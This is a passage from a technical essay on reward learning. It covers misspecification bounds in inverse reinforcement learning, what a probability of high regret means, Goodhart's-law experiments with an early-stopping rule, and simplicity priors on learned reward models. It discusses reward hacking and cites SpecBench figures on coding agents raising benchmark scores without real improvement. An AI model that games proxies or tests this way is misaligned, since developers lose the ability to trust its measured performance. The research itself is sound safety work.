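and yet the squared error ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² is more than half of the largest value it could have. The human model can be almost perfect everywhere and the inferred reward still badly wrong. Nor does the result depend on the person doing something that is obviously out of character. Each recorded action is the single most likely one for the person in that situation, in the sense that it has the highest probability density.

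The proof uses a true reward θ* far from the one the learner infers. It assumes that the person strongly favours a tiny interval around each action in the data, but only if θ* is their reward. The intervals are so narrow that this habit hardly changes the person's overall behaviour, which keeps the KL divergence small. But it makes the probability density at the recorded actions extremely high, so someone who knew about the habit would infer θ*. The learner infers a different reward because its model of the person leaves the habit out.

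Hong and colleagues illustrate this with a person who picks a number *a* between 0 and 1. The reward is *a*^θ(1 − *a*)^(1−θ), so a person with θ near 0 prefers low numbers and one with θ near 1 prefers high numbers. A noisily rational person picks each number with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. The peculiar person does the same, except that if θ is below 0.001, they multiply the probability of picking from a tiny interval around one particular number by a billion.

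If that interval is around 0.99 and a trillionth wide, the KL divergence between the peculiar person and the assumed model is only about 0.012. If the person picks 0.99, the learner infers a θ close to 1 when the true θ is close to 0, an error of almost the whole range.

However, the peculiar person picks a number inside the interval only about once in 1,700 tries, and the other picks follow the ordinary pattern. The recorded action is "most likely" only compared with other exact numbers. With ten recorded actions close to 0.99, each with its own interval, the chance that all ten fall inside their intervals is less than one in 10²².

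The proof of Theorem 2 avoids this difficulty by starting with the data and then constructing a person to fit them. It doesn't show that there is a person whose behaviour would usually mislead the learner. Hong and colleagues call the result unlikely in practice for much the same reasons: the proof places the person's bias at exactly the recorded actions, and those actions may not represent what the person normally does. In Shlegeris's terms, the theorem needs an adversary who sees the data and then designs the person, and reward learning normally has no such adversary.

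### The average error, and the assumption behind it

Their positive result, Theorem 3, replaces the adversary with an average over data sets:

E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(π*‖π̃)].

The left side averages over the actions the person might take. The right side counts errors in the human model only at the true reward, weighted by how often the person visits each situation. Errors about situations that never arise therefore don't increase the bound. If c is 1 and the average divergence is 0.02, the mean squared error is at most 0.04, which corresponds to an error of about 0.2. Cutting the divergence to a quarter would halve that error, so improving the model of human behaviour would improve the learned reward.

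The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. For a single unknown number θ, it means that the graph of each action's log-probability against θ must bend downwards everywhere by at least c. Such a graph has one peak, so each action has one best-fitting reward. The larger c is, the more precisely behaviour reveals the reward. In Hong and colleagues' example, someone who already prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla should never switch to vanilla because chocolate has become more rewarding. In general, once an action becomes less attractive as θ rises, it must not become more attractive as θ rises further.

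This fails in a simple case from the paper's own appendix. A person stands in the centre of a three-by-three grid, and θ can be anything from 0 to 10. Moving up is the best choice when θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. The probability of moving up therefore falls and then rises as θ increases, with a peak at each end.

When the learner sees the person move up, values of θ near 0 and near 10 fit almost equally well. A slight error in the human model could decide which fits better, and the inferred reward could then be wrong by nearly the whole range. This failure requires only a map on which two very different aims lead to the same first move, not a peculiar habit or an adversary. More observations from other squares might show which value is right, but Theorem 3 doesn't apply here.

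The strict form of the assumption fails even more widely. When a person is stuck where no action makes any difference, their choices don't depend on θ, so the graph is flat instead of bending downwards. The proof can still work with some flat cases, because it needs only enough bend on average over the recorded actions. But anyone using the theorem must then find out how much bend their data provide.

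The bounds can also be too loose to use. Hong and colleagues work out what Theorem 3 implies for a short-sighted person, whose discount factor γ* is lower than the value γ̃ that the learner assumes. (A discount factor is the weight placed on reward one step later, compared with reward now.) The average divergence is then at most

2 · |A| · R_max · |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)),

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest reward. For a person with a discount factor of 0.97, a learner that assumes 0.98, five actions and a largest reward of 3, this comes to 500. If the unknown reward lies between 1 and 4, no squared error can exceed 9, so the bound rules nothing out unless c is above about 111. The formula shows that the error must vanish as the two discount factors come together, but it says little about a gap of 0.01.

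### What the experiments found

The evidence that ordinary mistakes cause small errors therefore comes mainly from the experiments. Hong and colleagues began with three small navigation tasks, each on an 8-by-4 grid. The agent could move in four directions or stay still, and 30% of the time it moved in a direction it hadn't chosen. The reward was 3 for reaching the goal and 1 for reaching a nearer stopping point, while lava trapped the agent with no reward. The learner had to infer the goal's reward from 64 candidate values between 1 and 4.

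The researchers gave the simulated demonstrator one of two biases and gradually strengthened that bias. With the first, the demonstrator underestimated the chance of moving the wrong way, and so took dangerous routes to the goal. With the second, it was short-sighted and settled for the nearer stopping point. In all three tasks, small divergences between the assumed and actual behaviour were accompanied by small errors in the inferred reward, and the error grew less than proportionally to the divergence.

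The researchers then used Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward was the pad's horizontal position, with 32 candidate values, and there were again three versions. One simulated pilot misjudged how strongly the engines pushed sideways, and another hadn't finished learning the game. Each estimate used 10,000 observed actions, and they repeated the sampling ten times. They found the same pattern as on the grids.

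The researchers collected human data from ten people playing a simplified version with a limited set of actions. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the combined recordings and treated it as the true human policy. They then mixed this policy with a near-optimal one in varying proportions to represent human models of increasing accuracy. The error in the inferred pad position shrank as the human share of the mixture grew, with no sign of a sudden large mistake.

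The relationship between model error and reward error was stable across all fifteen combinations of task and bias. This is good evidence against the idea that any small mistake ruins reward inference, but much weaker evidence about rare disasters. Even if the fifteen were a random sample of real problems, which they weren't, an 18% failure rate would still produce fifteen successes 5% of the time. Each task also had only one unknown parameter, while a modern reward model has billions. And the mixtures approached human behaviour along a straight path, whereas real improvements in psychology may fix some biases and leave others untouched.

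The experiments also measured error in θ rather than regret, which could be high even if Theorem 3 holds. Hong and colleagues explain that some environments magnify small disagreements between rewards, so nobody can bound the loss of performance without knowing where the system will be used. Wilde and Alonso-Mora's robots showed the same problem, with large losses despite nearly correct weights.

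Other researchers have mostly cited the paper for its pessimistic results. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites it as evidence that reward inference can be highly brittle, including in continuous control. That fits Theorem 2, which concerns continuous actions, but the Lunar Lander experiments suggested otherwise.

### Large errors without a strange person

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate reached a more pessimistic conclusion with a different method. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they call log-concavity "rather opaque" and object to measuring error by the distance between rewards. For any reward R, R/1,000 and −R/1,000 are very close together but rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance based on how rewards rank policies. It is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 when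 the rankings are opposite, and about 0.5 for almost all pairs of rewards.

They prove that if the learner's discount factor differs at all from the person's, the distance between the inferred reward and the true one is not guaranteed to be below 0.5. The inferred reward may then be no closer to the true one than an unrelated reward would be.

This happens because very different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. We can add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to any reward at each step, where s and s′ are the situations before and after the step and Φ is any function of the situation. For a person with discount factor γ, the additions cancel from one step to the next and leave only a constant, so the person's behaviour doesn't change. For a different discount factor γ′, an amount (γ − γ′)Φ(s′) remains at each step. If γ is 0.98, γ′ is 0.99 and Φ reaches 1,000, this amount has a size of 10, far more than ordinary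 rewards of about 1. Since Φ has no upper limit, any gap between the discount factors, however small, can be unsafe.

This is compatible with the result for short-sighted people, where the error vanishes as the discount factors get closer, because the two results allow the learner different rewards. In the grid tasks the only unknown was the value of the goal, so the learned reward could not contain a hidden Φ. In a longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate note that their result about discount factors no longer applies if every permitted reward function rewards only a single transition. A flexible neural network is closer to the unrestricted case, although nothing in its training favours a large Φ.

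In the longer paper, Skalse and Abate also consider whether the bad cases are too odd to matter. They argue that, for most of their negative results, assuming an ordinary true reward doesn't help, because for every true reward there is another reward that produces the same behaviour but very different rankings elsewhere. The main exception is a result about small changes in behaviour, whose counterexample involves a person who is almost indifferent between outcomes. They also don't expect an assumption about the learner's bias to help much by itself. If the true reward could be anything, a learner biased towards simple rewards goes wrong whenever the true reward is the more complicated of two rewards that produce the same behaviour.

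Assumptions about both the true reward and the learner can help show that failure is unlikely. In an appendix to the shorter paper, Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is essentially worst-case and sketch a probabilistic version. They take a set of plausible rewards, such as simple ones, that contains the true reward with probability at least 1 − δ, and assume that the learner always returns a member of this set if one fits the data. If any two rewards in the set that could be confused with each other are close together, the inferred reward is close to the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof is still worst-case within the set, and the probability comes from how likely the set is to contain the true reward. This version excludes implausible rewards that fit the data equally well, but someone must justify the choice of set and the assumption about the learner.

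### The case for guarantees

In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* (2025), Skalse explains why he prefers proofs. He wants explicit, quantitative safety guarantees that rest on explicit assumptions other people can check. He doesn't think purely empirical methods can provide enough assurance for very powerful AI systems. Research into the internal workings of neural networks might eventually provide it, but in his view that field isn't moving fast enough. Learning theory already offers bounds on error and regret, which could apply even to systems more capable than people if researchers state them properly.

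He focuses on reward because he thinks it is the only way to give an AI system a goal that isn't limited by what people already know how to do. A chess program that imitates strong players may become slightly better than any of them, but it needs something like a reward to maximise if it is to invent new strategies and play far better than people. He expects that people will eventually give powerful systems a learned reward to pursue in open-ended settings, and will then need to know whether the method that produced the reward is reliable.

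The best-of-N example supports his doubts about testing. If developers test the flawed reward model on 100 prompts with N = 16, there is an 85% chance that they see no failures. If they then release the system with N = 10,000, it fails on 63% of prompts. The test accurately measured how the system behaves under weak search, but it gave almost no warning of how the system would behave under strong search. A coverage bound does give some warning, because it gets worse as N rises.

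But people can't always check the assumptions behind a guarantee, even when those assumptions are explicit. Log-concavity is an explicit assumption, yet Hong and colleagues couldn't say in general when it holds. They warn that relying on their bound when it doesn't hold could lead to a catastrophically wrong inference that nobody notices. Theorem 3 therefore provides only half of what Skalse asks for. The claim that 5% of training runs produce a certain flaw has the same weakness if nobody has measured the rate.

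Skalse also accepts that his programme leaves out a large part of the problem. The programme addresses outer alignment, which is whether the reward expresses what people want, but not inner alignment, which is whether a trained system actually pursues the reward it was trained on. He thinks inner alignment may turn out to be the bigger problem.

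## What a probability of high regret is a probability of

The previous section supposed that 5% of training runs produce a flawed reward model. To interpret that figure, we need to know which runs it covers. They could be repeats of one developer's training with new random numbers, repeats with new human judgements, or the training runs of every developer in the industry. The percentage could be different in each case.

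### Five sources of chance

Regret depends on five things that could have turned out differently. The true reward R expresses what people want. A sample S of human judgements, which depends on R, supplies the data. The learner turns the sample into a reward model R̂ = A(S, ω), where A is the learner's design and ω its random seed. An optimisation run, with random numbers ξ of its own, turns R̂ into a policy π. People then use the policy under conditions U, such as the prompts they send. The probability of failure is an average over all five:

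P(failure) = E[ 1{Reg(π; R, U) ≥ L} ], over R, S, (A, ω), ξ and U,

where 1{…} equals 1 if regret reaches the threshold L and 0 if it doesn't.

The random draw of a seed is the easiest to repeat. A developer can train again with another seed ω, and the share of seeds that end badly is an ordinary frequency. The seed sets both the network's initial weights and the order of the training examples. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), a study of unstable generalisation in language models, cites earlier work in which these two contributed equally to differences in performance on new examples. Developers can also repeat the optimisation run, which takes little compute for best-of-N and more for reinforcement learning.

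To repeat the data sample, a developer must pay for new judgements. Retraining on random subsets of the existing judgements costs less, but it can't reveal a mistake that all the judges share. The developer chooses the learner's design rather than drawing it at random, but can still try several designs and count how many fail.

The true reward R is different, because nobody can rerun the world with other human values. If a system serves many people who want different things, a developer can sample users and count how many want each thing. But when the doubt is about what a particular person wants, a probability over R only measures how strongly someone believes in each possibility. Probabilities over conditions of use mix frequency and belief, since developers can count last month's prompts but have to guess what people will ask next year.

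The overall probability therefore combines frequencies with beliefs, and more training runs improve only the estimates of the frequencies. Suppose there are two candidates for the true reward, and 2% of seeds fail if the first is correct, while 40% fail if the second is. A developer who gives the second candidate a 10% chance gets an overall probability of 5.8%, while one who gives it 1% gets about 2.4%. Another thousand seeds would measure the 2% and the 40% more precisely but wouldn't settle the disagreement over how likely the second candidate is.

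### What stays fixed, and where the threshold lies

An experiment's estimate of the probability of high regret leaves out variation from anything the experiment holds fixed. Developers often build all their reward models from a single pretrained language model. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models from different pretraining runs agreed much less on unfamiliar responses than reward models from the same run. The disagreement tended to grow during optimisation. A developer who repeated only the fine-tuning would therefore miss much of the variation, and would miss more if they compared the reward models only before optimisation.

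Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that data sampling, initial parameter values and training settings all markedly affected results. When they let more of these sources vary, an imperfect estimate of performance came closer to the ideal one, with about a fiftieth of the computation the ideal one needs. This suggests that a developer with a limited computing budget should vary several things at once instead of running many seeds with everything else fixed. However, their study was about comparing algorithms, and average performance is easier to estimate than the frequency of a rare disaster.

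The probability of high regret also depends on whether we average over prompts before or after comparing regret with L. Suppose the best policy earns 0.9 on every prompt and a failure earns 0. In the first scenario, every training run produces a policy that fails on 5% of prompts. In the second, 95% of runs produce a perfect policy and 5% produce one that fails on every prompt. Average regret is 0.045 in both. If L = 0.5 and we average regret over prompts first, the probability of high regret is zero in the first scenario and 5% in the second. The probability that a single response loses at least 0.5 is 5% in both. A company that releases one policy to millions of people would care a great deal about the difference between the scenarios, because a bad run in the second would fail all of its users.

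The choice of L can change which of two systems looks riskier. *SpecBench* (2026) measured how often coding agents raised their score without a real improvement. On Kernel-Bench, a set of tasks about speeding up low-level programs, GPT-5.1-Codex did this in 70.5% of evaluations and Claude Opus 4.5 in 84.0%, but GPT-5.1-Codex had the largest average gaps between measured and real performance. Claude Opus 4.5 is therefore worse if any gap counts as failure, but the order may reverse if only large gaps count. The averages alone don't show whether it does.

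### Goodhart's law in small artificial worlds

The experiment by Karwowski and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, shows what goes into one of these probabilities. They studied Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. In their version, the target is an imperfect reward, or "proxy".

Their environments were small enough to solve exactly. Some were square grids in which an agent moves until it reaches an exit, and some of these had a cliff that the agent could slip over. Others were trees of successive choices, or sets of 2 to 512 states with random rules for moving between them. For each environment, the researchers drew two reward functions at random. On the grids without a cliff, for example, an exit was usually worth a random amount between 0 and 1, and every other square a random amount between −1 and 0. The researchers then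 set a random share of the values, between 10% and 90%, to zero.

One of the two functions, R₀, served as the true reward. The researchers mixed it with the other, R₁, to make a series of ten proxies:

Rₜ = (1 − t)R₀ + tR₁, with t between 0 and 1.

The proxy is the true reward at t = 0 and a separate random function at t = 1. In environments with many states, two such functions are almost always nearly unrelated. The researchers optimised each proxy at 27 levels of pressure, using two methods that make the policy less random as the pressure rises, and recorded the true reward at each level.

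This gave 30,400 data points, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them, the figure given in the first section. The paper's introduction says this happens "with high probability", but its results section calls it "common (albeit not universal)". The second description fits better, since about four in five experiments showed no fall.

### What the 19.3% counts

The figure counts falls of any size, which the researchers measured by first rescaling the true reward so that the worst policy earns 0 and the best earns 1. They then subtracted the final true reward from the highest value reached along the way. Karwowski and colleagues report in an appendix that the sizes of these drops roughly follow an exponential distribution. If the average drop, among experiments that had one, is m, then

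P(drop ≥ L) ≈ 0.193 · e^(−L/m).

Two illustrative values of m show how much depends on the threshold.

| Smallest drop that counts | Probability if m = 0.1 | Probability if m = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| 0.1 | 7.1% | 11.7% |
| 0.3 | 1.0% | 4.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.13% | 1.6% |

Doubling the average drop leaves the headline figure unchanged but makes a drop of 0.5 about twelve times as likely. A rough fit is also least reliable for the largest drops.

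A drop also differs from regret. Suppose the true reward rises from 0.30 to 0.35 and stays there. The drop is zero, but regret is 0.65. If it rises to 0.95 and then falls to 0.90, the drop is 0.05 but regret is only 0.10. The 19.3% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the probability of high regret. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly distinguishes the largest fall in true reward during optimisation, the gap between proxy and true reward that optimisation encounters, and the largest such gap that any policy could produce. It also points out that a policy may exploit the proxy from the beginning, in which case nobody would see a rise followed by a fall.

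The 30,400 points aren't independent. Each pair of random rewards supplied ten proxies, so the points come from at most 3,040 separate draws. About 35% of the points come from the environments with random rules, only because the researchers tried more combinations of settings there. Nothing suggests that real tasks occur in those proportions.

The mixing parameter t also matters because it affects the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If R₀ and R₁ are unrelated and equally large, that angle is about 6° at t = 0.1, 45° at t = 0.5 and 84° at t = 0.9. In follow-up experiments, Karwowski and colleagues found that drops tended to grow with this angle (correlation 0.29), so choosing most of the proxies near t = 0 would probably have lowered the 19.3%. Drops also tended to be larger when the agent gave more weight to future rewards, though that correlation was only 0.07. The number of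 states made no clear difference.

The proxies also differ from learned reward models in where they go wrong. The error of a mixed proxy is Rₜ − R₀ = t(R₁ − R₀), so raising t increases the error everywhere in the same proportion. A learned reward model's errors are usually concentrated where data were scarce. The experiment had no training distribution, so it can't measure how often a model with low test error still makes a dangerous mistake.

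Readers made much the same complaint about a forum post in which Karwowski and colleagues presented the paper. One gave the example of a British colonial reward for dead snakes, which was a fair measure of snake control while people hunted wild snakes but became useless once they began to farm them. One of the paper's authors agreed that their angle treats all states and actions as equally important, which is probably far from the behaviour people would see in practice. Two rewards can look close on ordinary behaviour and still be far apart by the paper's measure.

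Of the five sources, this experiment varied the true reward and the environment. It had no data sample or learner, and it calculated the optimised policies numerically, so the optimisation involved almost no randomness. It also evaluated each policy in the same environment it was optimised in. Eisenstein and colleagues kept the task and data fixed and varied the seeds, so neither study's frequency can be substituted for the other's.

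### Why the true reward turns down

The paper is more informative about the cause of the fall than about its frequency. Take a policy π and list how often it takes each action a in each state s, counting later steps for less. Call these numbers η(s, a). The value of the policy under a reward R is then

J(π) = Σ η(s, a)R(s, a).

The value is linear in η, so we can think of each policy as a point and each reward as a direction. The points for all policies fill a polytope, a solid shape with flat faces, and each corner is the point of a policy that never chooses at random. Optimising a reward means moving as far as possible in its direction without leaving the polytope. Karwowski and colleagues measure the angle between two rewards after removing any part that doesn't affect how policies compare. Like Skalse and Abate's distance, this angle is zero when both rewards rank all policies in the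 same order.

A two-dimensional shape is enough to show the effect. Suppose the proxy and the true reward are vectors of length one, with the proxy pointing straight up and the true reward pointing 60° to the right of it. The optimiser starts in the middle and moves straight up. Each unit of movement adds 1 to the proxy and cos 60° = 0.5 to the true reward.

The optimiser then reaches an edge. If the edge slopes up and to the left at 45°, each unit moved along it still adds 0.71 to the proxy. But moving left lowers the true reward by more than moving up raises it, so the true reward changes by 0.5 × 0.71 − 0.87 × 0.71, or about −0.26. If the edge were steeper, at 70° to the horizontal, each unit would add 0.94 to the proxy and 0.17 to the true reward.

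An optimiser that always takes the steepest route gains less proxy reward per unit of movement after each edge it meets. Its direction therefore turns further from the proxy's own direction, which raises the risk of losing true reward. This explains why true reward is more likely to fall as optimisation pressure rises and less likely to fall when the proxy is close to it. The explanation relies on steepest ascent in the space of policies, and one reader of the forum post doubted that reinforcement learning on language models behaves much like that.

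### Stopping in time

The same geometry gives a stopping rule. Suppose a developer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. For a proxy of length one, the rule is to stop as soon as

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ.

With θ = 60°, the limit is 0.87. The optimiser may continue along the 70° edge, where the proxy gains 0.94 per unit, because every true reward within 60° of the proxy still rises. It must stop at the 45° edge, where the proxy gains only 0.71 per unit, because at least one such reward would fall. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, if the proxy's rate of gain never increases along the path, the rule picks the policy that has the best worst-case true reward of any on that path.

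The guarantee sometimes means giving up true reward. If the 45° edge slopes to the right instead, the proxy still gains 0.71 per unit, so the rule still stops. But the true reward would have gained 0.97 per unit, nearly the fastest rate possible. The rule uses only the size of the angle, not which side of the proxy the true reward lies on.

In the experiments, where the researchers knew both rewards, the rule prevented every fall. The average loss of true reward ranged from 10% in the environments with random rules to 44% on the grids with a cliff. Among the experiments that would have had a fall, the line Karwowski and colleagues fitted shows a net benefit from stopping early only when the fall would have exceeded about 0.21. The line explains just 23% of the variation, so it is a rough guide. Still, someone who wants a high average reward would often do better without the rule. It makes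 sense mainly for a developer who can't accept a large fall, and the paper recommends it for cases where avoiding a fall is essential.

One forum reader expected the rule to stop too early to be useful. In a Mario game, learning to move right at first also increases the chance of falling into a pit, so a reward for falling in would rise and then drop as the agent learned to jump. The rule would then have to stop before the first jump. Another reader replied that a limit on the angle can exclude a true reward as perverse as that one. This is correct only if θ is small enough, and a developer has to estimate θ. If the real angle is larger than θ, the policy may turn out as bad as it would without the rule. The guarantee therefore depends on the probability that the estimate of θ is right.

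The paper suggests estimating θ from the learning method and the amount of data, or from expert judgements of the true reward. In an appendix, it also proposes asking for more feedback whenever the rule would stop, then continuing with a better proxy and a smaller θ. This process ends at the best policy if feedback can eventually shrink θ to zero.

Stopping early chooses among the policies that the optimiser happens to pass through. Karwowski and colleagues also derive a training method that looks for the best worst-case reward among all policies. For a proxy of length one, it amounts to

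maximise η∥ − tan(θ) · η⊥,

where η∥ is the part of the policy's list of frequencies that lies along the proxy's direction and η⊥ is the length of the rest. The second term penalises behaviour that the proxy doesn't reward but that some possible true reward might punish. The penalty weight is 0 when θ is 0, 1 at 45° and 5.7 at 80°. Any policy that no small change can improve is also the best overall, so the search can't get stuck at a poor solution. The researchers tested the stopping rule but not this method. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes a similar approach, training policies against a whole set of plausible rewards that are sufficiently correlated with the true one.

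### Which cases belong in the count?

One reader of the forum post called the random choice of reward functions "an extremely dubious assumption", because pairs chosen this way are usually almost unrelated. This is an instance of the reference-class problem in philosophy. Any event belongs to many collections of similar events, the frequency differs between collections, and nothing about the event determines which collection to use.

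Suppose a developer has trained 200 reward models and four led to disaster, a rate of 2%. Ten of the 200 used a new group of judges, and two of those ten led to disaster, a rate of 20%. The next run will use the new judges and also a larger network. The ten runs resemble it more closely than the full 200 do, but two failures in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%. No earlier run matches the next one exactly, so the developer has no observed failure rate for runs exactly like it.

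A developer who treats the probability as a degree of belief must still decide which of these records should guide that belief. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that this problem affects the other main interpretations of probability as well as the one based on frequencies.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) distinguishes finding the probability of a single case from predicting many cases at once. It argues that statistical methods can greatly reduce the reference class problem for many cases but can't solve it for a single one. In reward learning, these methods are more useful for estimating failures during use, where a developer may have millions of responses to check predictions against. They help much less with estimating the chance that one large, expensive training run goes wrong.

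The best reply to the objection is that other people can criticise and change a sampling scheme once it is stated. Karwowski and colleagues said exactly how they drew their rewards, so readers could identify the step they distrusted. Anyone can repeat the experiment with other draws, and some researchers have in effect done so, although they counted somewhat different events. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) used handwritten proxies, and Karwowski and colleagues say that most of them led to reward hacking, where the policy exploits the proxy at the expense of the true reward. This happened even with some proxies that were positively correlated with the true reward, but not with highly correlated ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* comes closer to practice because its proxies were trained on the gold reward model's labels.

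*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under broad conditions, the true reward either moves steadily in one direction as a proxy is strengthened or changes direction once. The theorem doesn't establish how often each of these happens, so it can't replace these counts.

Worst-case analysis has a milder version of the same problem. It needs no probabilities, but the analyst still has to choose which reward functions to allow. That choice is easier to overlook than a list of probabilities, but the previous section's results about discount factors depended heavily on it.

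If the probability of high regret stays near 1% under every scheme that critics propose, the choice of scheme hardly matters. If it ranges from 1% to 30%, a developer has to find out which scheme most resembles the actual training process, because trying several schemes does not show which one is right and averaging the results would hide the disagreement.

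## How the learner's inductive biases change the probability of failure

To find a scheme that resembles actual training, we have to describe which reward functions training tends to return. We can do this with P(R̂ | S), the probability that training on a sample S of human judgements produces the reward model R̂ when only the random seed varies. Nobody can write this distribution down for a large neural network, so a likelihood analysis has to use a simpler model.

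Many different reward models can achieve good test accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues call this problem underspecification, meaning that a training procedure gives reliable results on new examples from the training distribution but variable results elsewhere. According to *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which of the functions that fit the data a network learns depends on the optimiser, the network's architecture, the order of the training data and even the way software splits text into pieces. The agenda lists as an open problem how much the network's random starting weights affect which function it learns.

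Here, "inductive bias" means only a learner's tendency to learn some functions over others that fit the data equally well. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the term differently, for flaws in the preference data, such as people's tendency to choose longer answers. Any learner that fits the data will pick up such a flaw.

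### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Suppose each response is truly worth either 0 or 1, and nobody has judged response y. For every possible true reward function that gives y a 1, there is another that gives y a 0 and agrees with the first on every other response. If all these functions are equally likely to be the true one, the probability that y is worth 1 is still one half after seeing the judgements, so any learner's prediction for y is wrong half the time on average. This is the core of the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learner beats any other on cases outside its data when performance is averaged over all possible truths.

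If we treat the learner's output in the same even-handed way, failure becomes almost certain. Suppose a good response scores 0.9, and training is equally likely to give each of 20 unjudged, worthless responses a score of 0 or 1. Full optimisation selects the good response only if all 20 score 0, which has a probability of about one in a million. An analyst who won't favour some reward functions over others therefore ends up close to the worst-case answer.

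A likelihood analysis needs an assumption about both the learner's inductive biases and the true reward. For example, a learner that prefers short answers will do well only if people like short answers. Worst-case analysis can do without such an assumption, but it then guarantees nothing about responses that the training data don't cover.

Learning can succeed despite the theorems, because nobody believes that all rewards are equally likely. For example, someone who likes one clear explanation will usually like a similar one. The hard part is turning such regularities into probabilities.

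### A prior that favours simple functions

Bayesian inference starts with a prior P(f), the probability of each function f before any data arrive, and updates it according to how well f predicts the data. For two reward functions f and g,

P(f | S) / P(g | S) = [ P(f) / P(g) ] · [ P(S | f) / P(S | g) ].

If f and g give the recorded choices the same probability, the last ratio is 1 and the data leave the prior odds unchanged. This is usually the case with dangerous errors, where f and g differ only on responses that nobody judged.

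For a neural network, a natural prior comes from drawing the weights at random. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, define P(f) as the probability that a network with random weights computes f. Many settings of the weights produce the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, review evidence that this probability falls roughly exponentially as a function becomes more complicated. An idealised version is

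P(f) ∝ 2^(−K(f)),

where K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest description of f. Nobody can compute K exactly, so researchers use substitutes based on data compression.

A simplicity prior makes each particular error extremely rare without making errors rare overall. Each faulty reward model from the earlier sections is less probable than the correct one because "score everything correctly, except for response b" takes longer to describe than "score everything correctly". Suppose there are a million unjudged worthless responses. Picking out one of them takes about 20 bits, so each particular exception is about a million times less probable than the correct function, before counting the bits needed to say that there is an exception. But there are also a million possible exceptions, so the two factors cancel. If saying that there is an exception takes another c bits, the odds of exactly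 one exception against none are about 2^(−c), or 1 in 128 for c = 7.

A bias towards simplicity can also favour the wrong function. If "longer answers are better" fits the data as well as the true reward and is 10 bits shorter, the learner favours it by odds of 1,024 to 1, and failure is the expected result. Skalse and Abate objected to relying on simplicity alone for this kind of reason.

A few well-chosen judgements would correct the mistake. Suppose people compare a good short answer with a bad long one. The true reward predicts that they pick the short one 75% of the time, the length rule predicts 25%, and the true reward is right. Each judgement then multiplies the odds in favour of the true reward by 3 if the person picks the short answer, or by 1/3 if they pick the long one. On average, about 13 judgements are enough to cancel odds of 1,024 to 1 against it. If length and quality never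 conflict in the comparisons, collecting more judgements won't change the odds.

### Does training sample from a posterior?

The posterior P(f | S) describes guess and check, a procedure in which a developer repeatedly draws random weights until a draw fits the data. Real training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a form of gradient descent that works on small random batches of examples. The Bayesian analysis is useful here only if the two procedures return similar functions about equally often.

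Part of the argument that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) behaves like Bayesian sampling is mathematical. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analyses SGD with a constant step size. The weights move towards an optimum and then bounce around it, and with suitable settings the bouncing approximates draws from a posterior. This result covers the region around a single optimum, but very different reward models may lie near different optima. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) considers the choice between optima. The chance that a posterior sample lands near a given optimum is proportional to the total probability of the basin around it, and the equation for SGD closely resembles one that generates such samples.

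Mingard and colleagues tested the idea by training between 10,000 and a million networks in each set-up, on tasks with two possible labels, and counting how often each function appeared. They then estimated the posterior with an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks. These estimates correlated closely with the observed frequencies. The posterior probabilities of functions that fit the data ranged over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD mostly returned the few functions with the highest probabilities. An earlier experiment in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) gave a similar result for networks learning a Boolean function.

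Mingard and colleagues claim only that the posterior is the main influence, and they report smaller differences that depend on the optimiser's settings. Those differences may be too large for safety work, because any one probability can be wrong by a factor of ten even when the correlation is close over so many orders of magnitude. They also counted two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels on a test set, even if they disagreed on all other inputs, where disagreement matters for reward models. Their posterior also excludes any function that makes an error on the training data. This is too strict for reward models, because people's comparisons are inconsistent and a model that matched all of them would partly be fitting noise.

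Joar Skalse, who now argues for proofs in reward learning, is one of the paper's authors.

Recent papers disagree about the volume hypothesis. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes it as the idea that, apart from the loss, the relative volumes of regions of weight space mainly determine which networks gradient descent produces. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved that guess and check can do much worse than gradient descent in matrix factorisation, where a simple network reconstructs a hidden table of numbers from a few measurements by multiplying several tables of weights.

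For a class of networks that includes purely linear ones, guess and check provably gets worse as the network gets wider, until it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. For linear networks with suitably scaled random weights, it provably improves with depth and becomes perfect in the limit. Gradient descent did well throughout the experiments. The posterior can therefore be a good or a bad model of training, depending on the network's shape.

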